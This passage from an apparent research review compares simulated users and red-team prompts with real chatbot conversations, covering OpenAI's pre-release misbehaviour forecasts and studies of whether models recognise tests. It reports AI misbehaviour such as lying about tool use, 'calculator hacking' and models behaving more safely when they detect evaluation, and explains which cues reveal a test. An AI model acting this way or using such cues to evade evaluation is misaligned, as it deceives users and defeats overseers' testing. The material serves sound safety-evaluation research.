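Zhou and colleagues tried to remove these habits with a prompt on 50 tau-bench tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on those tasks. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people. A test of one prompt on 50 tasks doesn't rule out prompting as a fix, but it shows that correcting one habit can make another less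 realistic.

### Models trained to imitate users

Naous and colleagues trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. It learned to predict the user's messages rather than the assistant's replies, which ordinary chat models learn to predict. It based its predictions on a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far, and also learned to recognise when the user would leave. An AI-text detector gave its opening messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

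The researchers then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks with different simulated users. Its average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues call the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't test real users on these tasks, so nobody knows which figure is closer to what GPT-4o would score with them. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the required information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some real users do that, but a small model that loses track of its goal would too.

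The tau-bench results make the second explanation more plausible. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2, and the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, however, its writing was the closest to real users' of the 24 simulators, though it had trained on WildChat, the source of the test conversations. A model trained on open-ended chats may imitate them well but still be poor at following a detailed script about an airline booking.

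Zerhoudi and colleagues had more success in their narrower setting. They trained a small model on real search messages, then repeatedly generated new ones, kept those that a classifier scored as most human, and trained the model on them again. Training on the real messages alone brought the AUC down to 0.45, and four further rounds left it between 0.42 and 0.50. Three human readers, asked to pick out the simulated user, were right about the prompted simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials but about the trained one in only 4 to 11. Guessing would give about 15, so the simulated conversations must still have differed from the real ones in some way that made them seem more human, although the researchers conclude that readers can't tell the trained simulator from a real user.

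The trained simulator also brought test scores closer to those of real users on one year's conversations. The researchers ran a keyword search with each message and scored the top results from 0 to 1. Real messages averaged 0.016. The prompted simulator's messages scored 0.136 higher and a terse version's scored 0.087 higher. The trained simulator's scored 0.014 higher, a difference that was not statistically detectable. On a smaller, easier set from another year, none of the simulators differed detectably from real users.

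The search seems to have used each message on its own, which exaggerates the problem. A follow-up such as "and the cheaper one?" finds nothing without the conversation before it, and a working assistant would fill in the missing context. In the researchers' own comparison of search systems, filling in that context raised a keyword search's score from 0.088 to 0.225.

Simulators matter in training as well as testing. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. The copy trained with a role-playing chat model won only 51% of its comparisons with the untrained original, while the copy trained with a model of WildChat users won 58%. Using a larger role-playing model did not help. These results are good evidence that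 realistic simulated users are useful for training, but they don't show which simulator measures a finished agent most accurately.

### One simulated user for everyone

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lost in Simulation* whether simulators represent some people better than others. They chose 18 tasks from tau-bench's shop so that simulated users succeeded half the time overall. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

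In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The overall difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were not significant.

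It is unclear how much of the gap was caused by wording. The two American groups wrote messages of almost the same length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and were about equally polite, and the study does not report how much dialect appeared in the messages. A single simulated user gives one success rate, which hides the 11-point difference between groups. Giving the simulator a local name and city moved its results closer to those of Indian participants but further from those of Kenyan participants.

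Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators make hard tasks look too hard. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that the simulated user had failed in all five trial runs. Some of that difference would probably have appeared in a second set of simulated runs too, because a simulated user that succeeds at a task one time in five will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

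### What makes the agent succeed more often

Tone is the most noticeable difference between simulated and real users, but it probably explains little of the inflated success. *Lost in Simulation* found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated messages and 19.9% of human ones. When the simulator was told to use such expressions at most once or twice per conversation, success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. That drop is about three successes in 90 runs, which could easily be chance. Politeness also had little effect on accuracy in the multiple-choice experiments.

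Withheld information is a stronger candidate, since coding agents did worse when requests left out details. But a customer service agent can ask for what is missing. If a customer gives the order number only when asked, the agent needs an extra turn, and the task fails only if the agent guesses the number or the customer leaves before giving it.

Impatience therefore matters, and simulated users have very little of it. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when playing the user, almost never ended a conversation where the real user had. When a person gives up halfway, the task is left unfinished and the agent scores 0. Impatience could plausibly lower agents' scores in this way, but none of these studies varied patience while keeping everything else the same.

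People also make mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the human errors would also occur in real service, where customers misremember orders and overlook questions. Others come from the experiment, because participants have to keep track of someone else's purchases, such as a keyboard and a thermostat. Real customers usually know what they want, so the agent might do better with them than with role-players. Part of the measured gap between simulated and human users may therefore come from errors that role-playing adds to the human results.

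### Whether simulators can still rank agents

A developer choosing between two agents may not need their true success rates, because a simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score still ranks them correctly. But the ranking can be wrong if cooperative simulated users help weak agents more than strong ones. This is a real risk, since GPT-4o's lead over a smaller model in ChatBench shrank when people used the two models.

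*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for simulators. The researchers paid 107 crowd workers about $10,000 in total to solve mathematics problems or write documents in 909 conversations with nine models, and to rate the models. Simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much and can be repeated at will. The researchers compared ratings from simulated and human conversations across 27 combinations of model and task type. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of each user's knowledge, preferences and style raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

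However, each profile came from the human conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so it gave the simulator some information about how that conversation had gone. No such information would exist for a new agent. The correlations also partly reflect agreement about which tasks are hard, not just which models are good.

Simulators are least reliable for comparing agents that perform similarly. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 agents on tau-bench's successor and used a language model to judge the simulated conversations. The judge's ranking of the agents had a correlation with the automatic success score of 0.94 using one simulator and 0.93 using another. But when two agents' success rates were within ten points, the judge preferred the agent with the lower rate 31% of the time. No people talked to these agents, so the high correlations show only that two ways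 of scoring simulated conversations agree.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' simulator also ranked search systems much as human assessors did. That agreement came from a model's judgements of the search results and did not depend on how the simulated user wrote, so it provides little evidence about whether unrealistic messages distort a ranking.

The most direct evidence comes from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that ran the 451-person study. They tested six simulators against 351 real sessions of people working with agents on things like web apps and games. One simulator's ranking of the agents best matched a ranking based on real users' reactions, but a different simulator behaved most like those users, so a simulator can apparently be useful for ranking agents without being the most realistic.

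The same researchers planted ten faults in a simulator to test whether existing measures of realism would detect them. One fault made the simulated user approve broken work, and another made it favour a particular agent. Of the four existing sets of measures, the behavioural part of the 451-person study's index detected none of the faults, and the other three sets detected five or six each. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had also designed the faults. Favouritism is a particular problem for the defence of simulators, because it changes the ranking of agents and all four existing sets missed it.

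The 451-person study suggests a compromise in which researchers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Bodhwani and colleagues' results suggest focusing most of the human testing on agents with nearly equal simulator scores.

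## Red-team inputs compared with samples of real conversations

Developers usually want a simulated customer to behave like a real one, but a red-team tester who wants to provoke a harmful response may have good reason to write something that few customers would.

### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

A safety test can check whether a model ever fails in a certain way, or estimate how often it does so in use. A single failure shows that the model can fail that way, however odd the prompt. To estimate how often it fails, the tester needs prompts that represent real traffic, or enough information about that traffic to reweight the test prompts.

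Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 100 of 500 red-team prompts. The developer can't work out from this 20% failure rate how many users will receive a harmful reply, because nobody knows how often users send prompts like these. A random sample of traffic can be used to estimate how often failures occur, but it can miss rare ones. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes a way to forecast failures from sampled conversations, therefore still treats red-teaming as necessary for finding rare failures.

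Prompts can contain real users' words and still not represent real use. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses chat histories from people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their use of chatbots. Other models then write new replies at each point in these histories. Because the sample includes only people who reported harm, a model's failure rate on it would probably be much higher than its rate among users in general.

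### Who writes red-team prompts

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or used red-team data sets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None reported working with experts from other fields on red-teaming.

Twenty of the 22 papers treated red-teaming as a search problem, aiming to find as many different successful attacks as possible. Nineteen worked with single messages instead of longer conversations. They rarely considered which group of users a harm would affect. This approach makes sense for finding failures, but it gives researchers little reason to ask how an ordinary person would word a request.

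The interviews give only a limited view of red-teaming inside AI companies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people through public data sets and papers, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed.

Ten of the interviewees had reused other people's prompts, often from AdvBench or BeaverTails, two widely used collections of harmful requests. They did this partly to make their results comparable with earlier papers. Reuse can spread one group's phrasing to many later tests. One interviewee said that BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of its sentences reword the same ones.

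Red-team inputs are also limited in language. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), standard collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench are entirely in English, while nearly half the exchanges in WildChat are in other languages. The paper adds that red-teamers who know Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin are scarce, and that automated methods lack the idioms and cultural knowledge needed to write realistic prompts in those languages.

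### How the wording differs

Red-team requests often state a harmful purpose outright. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that many of the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench openly signal wrongdoing, such as "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers seldom write like this because such wording makes a refusal more likely. That is plausible for attackers who know about the model's safeguards, but Golchin and Wetter did not check it against logs of real attacks.

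They have stronger evidence that the prompts are repetitive. They measured how similar the prompts were in meaning and found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. When they removed prompts above a somewhat lower similarity threshold, only 207 remained.

Repeated requests make a failure rate on AdvBench less precise than it would be if all the prompts were independent. If a model fails on 5% of prompts, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 520 independent prompts and 1.5 points with 207. Repetition can also shift the rate itself, because a request that appears in twenty versions counts twenty times.

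Real traffic also contains repetition, such as the copied jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues found in WildChat. Those copies belong in an estimate of prevalence because people sent them. The repetition in AdvBench reflects only how the prompts were written.

Other red-team prompts hide their purpose in a long story or a set of instructions. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an average length of about 18 tokens for direct requests from HarmBench and 142 for disguised ones from the WildJailbreak collection. The researchers who built WildJailbreak identified tactics that real users had tried in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then had language models combine them into new prompts. They acknowledge in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) that these prompts "do not fully resemble in-the-wild user queries" and may have picked up the style of the models that wrote them.

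Real users, not just test authors, sometimes make risky requests that are short and direct. *MinorBench* (2025) examined students' messages to classroom chatbots, including 26,525 prompts from one general teaching chatbot. Some students asked plainly about pickpocketing a teacher or building a bomb. Many were probably curious or joking and had no reason to disguise their questions. *MinorBench* doesn't give counts of direct and disguised requests, so we can't tell how common the direct ones are.

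People in distress may express themselves much less directly. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company where several of them work. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for thoughts of self-harm and their urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the product's separate safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources.

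A test made of explicit questions would not have revealed that gap in the classifier. Stamatis and colleagues also ran four published safety tests on Ash and several general-purpose models. Almost every model scored close to 100% on two of them, one made up of unambiguously unsafe requests and the other of attempts to get round safeguards over several messages. Such tests can confirm that a model handles obvious cases, but they no longer separate better models from worse ones.

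The researchers then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash and found three in which someone mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. We can't compare this rate with the test scores, because the tests ran Ash without the product's additional safeguards. The users had also agreed to share their conversations for research, and may differ from users who had not. The most useful evidence on prevalence comes from a random sample of 600 conversations, which clinicians read without knowing how the software had classified them. Six of these mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash offered crisis resources in all six. With a sample of this size, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 200 conversations.

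### A comparison of red-teamers and ordinary users

Few studies directly compare the language of red-team inputs with that of real conversations. The largest, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), gathered 2.2 million conversations from sources including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. It analysed about 104,000 of them, using measures such as length, readability, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was to a language model.

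In 94% of comparisons between data sets, the difference was small or negligible. The largest differences were between the two DEF CON events, which suggests that how an event is organised can affect language more than whether the participants are red-teamers.

Creo and colleagues also compared jailbreaks with normal conversations and again found little difference. Messages in successful jailbreaks were slightly longer. If we picked one message from a successful jailbreak and one from a normal conversation at random, the jailbreak message would be longer about 60% of the time.

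However, the researchers identified jailbreaks by scoring messages for toxic language. This method would count swearing at ChatGPT as a jailbreak attempt and might count a polite request for dangerous instructions as normal. The researchers also read a sample of conversations from DEF CON and from a site where people shared ChatGPT conversations, and found that most were not attacks.

The study is good evidence that people at red-teaming events write with about the same complexity as other chatbot users. It doesn't test whether they are more direct, because it doesn't measure whether a request states a harmful purpose, and a blunt request can have the same simple grammar and vocabulary as a disguised one. Its data also come from live conversations, so its findings may not apply to prepared collections such as AdvBench.

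### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

To estimate how often a new model will misbehave, OpenAI replays real conversations with it before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard what came after it.
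2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have a language model apply it to every reply. The share of replies that show the misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

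Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they made the forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved the method and revised the forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

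To protect privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details. It also left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other software uses the models. It left out conversations with attached files for technical reasons.

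The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining traffic. People who don't share their data may discuss more sensitive subjects or write more freely. If so, the comparison after release would not show the difference, because it leaves out the same people.

Another limitation is that the user's messages are fixed, so any after the first respond to an older model's replies. The new model writes only one reply, so the simulation can't show a harm that develops over several exchanges with it. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but that may be partly because users are hard to simulate.

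### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from real traffic and had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of prohibited content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

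Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts were ties. All three concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on these prompts, so the prompts gave no prediction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the Challenging Prompts seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with little change, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16. The simulation is probably better, but the margin depends on a few cases.

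Both sets of prompts in this comparison contain real users' language, but OpenAI chose one set at random and the other for past failures. The comparison is therefore about how to choose prompts, and its result doesn't show whether invented prompts would produce less accurate forecasts than real ones. The choice matters because a model can improve on messages that caused trouble before and still get worse on others, or the reverse.

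The forecasts of how often each misbehaviour would occur correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's real rates are used as the forecast instead.

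The first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than simply assuming that rates don't change. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. These included 8 of the 11 whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Developers most need to know about the large changes, but they can't tell before release which rates will change that much.

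The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
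| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while an assumption of no change would have missed it. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a fall, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

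Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later simulated that release and searched for unlisted misbehaviour. But this is a single example and a fairly common misbehaviour, so it is unclear how many rarer ones the search would miss.

### Why some forecasts were wrong

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay does not match the conditions of the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran two simulations of GPT-5.4. One used people's conversations with GPT-5.2, as a real forecast would, and the other used their conversations with GPT-5.4.

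Both simulations used the same model under the same conditions, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. The second simulation drew its conversations from the same traffic used to measure the real rates, so its remaining error comes from the replay conditions.

The replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. If they had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

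This puts a rough upper limit on how much changes in users' language can have affected these forecasts. The conversations with GPT-5.2 date from December 2025 and January 2026, and those with GPT-5.4 from March. Any changes in wording, topics and earlier replies between those periods would together have produced an error of no more than about 2.5-fold. But a few months is a short time for people's habits to change, and both groups were using the same product. The result might not hold after a major change, such as the introduction of a tool that gives people a new reason to use the model.

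Tools also make it harder to match real conditions. Search results and files change over time, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause damage. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. A second model tried to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

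### How often the model recognised the simulation as a test

Evaluation awareness is another potential source of error, since a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 by asking it to label whole conversations as real or as tests, and by checking its written reasoning for references to tests or oversight.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
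|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included coding problems, mathematics competitions, and tests for signs of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest rate among the six groups of tests.

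These are strong results for realism, but the simulation used GPT-5.2's own past conversations. In a real forecast, an unreleased model would continue a conversation that contains another model's replies. Those replies might reveal that the conversation is a replay, which this comparison does not test.

### Forecasts from old public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could replace those conversations. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

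There were good reasons to expect poor forecasts. People had written these messages to much older models two to three years earlier. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), frequent users also account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft Copilot logs. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had only one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

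The forecasts were nevertheless off by a factor of only about three on average for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Recent ChatGPT conversations gave better forecasts than WildChat, with an average error of 1.75-fold compared with 2.44-fold in Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison. Individual WildChat forecasts could be much worse, though 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but not to tell whether a rate has doubled.

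Sheahan and Carroll found that the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, had errors about 37 times as large as the other kinds. Since a forecast can't be wrong by a factor of less than one, a simple average over all 19 kinds would be at least 12. The threefold average must therefore have been calculated differently, and it doesn't show that some errors were very large.

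The likely reason is that WildChat contains few requests that would lead a model to use tools or carry out a long task. If so, rewording the old messages to match current users' style would not help much. The researchers would need conversations in which people ask for these newer kinds of work.

Outside researchers also can't see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to judge whether the model was being deceptive. Without that reasoning, the average error across all kinds of misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of whether models hid their uncertainty became about three times worse.

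WildChat was less reliable for comparing similar models. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a comparison of models from several companies, results on real users' prompts agreed much more closely with those of another test. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two tests' rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

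The two methods use very different language. Most of the WildChat conversations are brief, everyday exchanges written by people, while Petri's are longer and written by a language model to put another model under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may reveal a general tendency that also appears in high-stakes situations. More cautiously, they suggest that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, the agreement between the two methods would provide little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

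The models' scores also followed similar trends over time with both methods, so some of the agreement may come from newer models doing better. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured its own company's models, although using another OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the models' order. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some models' names in the Petri results from their release dates.

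Forecasts and rankings can therefore be useful even when the user language is old or unrepresentative. The WildChat forecasts were useful for ordinary chat even though the messages were years old, and Petri produced almost the same ranking as WildChat without using any real messages. Neither comparison varied only the wording, so language may still have contributed to the errors. But the largest errors came from conditions that differed from the real product and from tasks missing from the conversations, which more realistic wording would not fix.

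## Whether models recognise a test from the way the user writes

Unrealistic wording could also distort a safety test by revealing that it is a test. If a model associated the wordy, polite messages of simulated users with tests, it might respond to them more cautiously and so look safer in the test than it is in use.

This argument assumes that users' messages in tests differ from real ones, that models use the difference to recognise tests, and that they behave differently as a result. Benchmark prompts and simulated users' messages often do differ from real users' messages. The evidence that models recognise tests by the user's wording is much weaker, and the evidence on whether they then behave differently is mixed.

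### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it.

OpenAI measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 by asking the model whether conversations were tests and by searching its reasoning for mentions of being tested. Asking suggests the possibility to the model, so the result is probably an upper limit on how often it would notice a test unprompted. Searching gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. To find out whether recognition matters, researchers have to compare how a model behaves when it recognises a test and when it doesn't.

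Models often don't mention that they are being tested, even when the test is artificial. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) searched the reasoning of two models working on synthetic tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never referred to a benchmark, test or experiment in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and MiMo-V2.5 did so in 37 of 44,240. A search like this can't show whether the models recognised a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed scored better on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test.

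### Benchmark format and academic tone

Some researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. They record its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and train a simple classifier called a linear probe to tell tests from real prompts using those numbers. The training examples are usually benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose, so a probe can succeed just by detecting answers lettered A to D.

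In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts that separated purpose (test or real use) from format. The real prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Devbunova had another model rewrite some of them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without adding any mention of a test. The conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

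The standard probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts, while the corrected probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of each kind that each probe labelled as tests.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Corrected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
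| ShareGPT prompts | Real use | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts, recast | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

When Devbunova gave the real prompts an academic tone without changing their format, the standard probe labelled almost none of them as tests. With both the academic tone and the benchmark format, it labelled about 90% as tests, slightly fewer than with the format alone.

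This is good evidence that probes trained in the usual way detect format, but weaker evidence that the model ignores tone. Format separated the training examples almost perfectly, so the probe could classify them well without using a subtler cue, even if the activations contained one. Four lettered answers in a prompt are also a reasonable sign of a test, since few people ask ChatGPT for help that way.

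The corrected probe may have learned only to recognise the data sets, rather than the difference between tests and real use. It correctly labelled the opening line of every MuTual dialogue as a test, although little in those lines would show a reader that they came from one. It also labelled none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. A probe that had learned to detect a prompt's purpose should have caught at least some of them.

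Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 32 open models to classify Devbunova's prompts themselves. The best model reached an AUC of only 0.622, where 0.5 is guessing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on an earlier set of chat transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts. Devbunova's corrected probe had separated the same kinds of prompt almost perfectly using that model's activations, so a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use when asked to classify the prompts.

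In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues paraphrased prompts from an existing test of whether models can tell evaluation from deployment. Even neutral paraphrases significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models, although other models improved. Wording therefore did affect the models' judgements, but the experiment doesn't show that they take natural wording as a sign of real use.

A probe trained on the original prompts still separated the paraphrased ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing disrupts a model's answer but not its internal representation of a test. However, the paraphrases kept each prompt's subject matter, which the probe could have relied on.

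### Cues in whole conversations

A single prompt offers few cues that it is a test, but a whole conversation also contains follow-up messages, the assistant's replies and often the output of tools. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge whether each came from a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

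Li and colleagues chose the best-performing combination of up to five questions for each judge from a list of 20. One question asks whether the conversation seems to have emerged naturally, "through spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups", or to have been planned. They report the combinations for six judges, and four of these include that question. This is some evidence that the manner of a conversation helps to reveal a test, but a judge could also answer the question by considering the task.

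Asking about spontaneity and tone was less useful on transcripts from Petri, in which a language model writes the user's messages. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78% of these transcripts to be tests when asked this question, but at least 94% when asked each of its other three questions. GPT-5.4 judged 42% to be tests, but 78% when asked whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a product. If a simulated user's style were the main sign of a test, asking about style should have worked better here.

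The content of a user's message can also reveal a test. One business task in the collection included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 judged the task to be real work because real work also gets reviewed. Rewriting the sentence in a casual style would not remove the clue.

The assistant's replies also affect these judgements. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions that involved six different assistants. Differences between the assistants accounted for 11.25% of the variation in realism scores. Every judge rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

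Opus 4.5's users might have written differently, so Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the first user message and the first reply. The assistant's identity then accounted for 2.8% of the variation. When each judge wrote its own reply to the same message, the figure fell to 1.0%, and the messages sent to Opus 4.5 now looked the most like tests. The assistant's style rather than its users' messages had apparently made those sessions look real. But all the messages came from real users, so the experiment doesn't show how much a simulated user would stand out.

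The assistant's style could be a clue in a forecast like OpenAI's, where a new model continues another model's conversation, but not in a live test, where the model has written all the earlier replies itself. When Li and colleagues had judges rewrite up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the original assistant's identity still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation.

### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

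A conversation can seem like a test because of the task or because of its surroundings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, their work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A request to change another model's values may look like a test however realistic the conversation is, while an implausible file listing can reveal that a routine coding job is a test. They call the surroundings the "environment", which includes both the user's messages and the output of tools.

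To hold the task constant, the researchers took sessions in which institute staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarised each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played the user and produced the tools' output while another model attempted the task again. Three Claude models saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to identify the simulated one. The best was right 62% of the time, and the others did no better than guessing. Evidently, the models could not reliably recognise a test built on an ordinary coding task just because a language model played the user.

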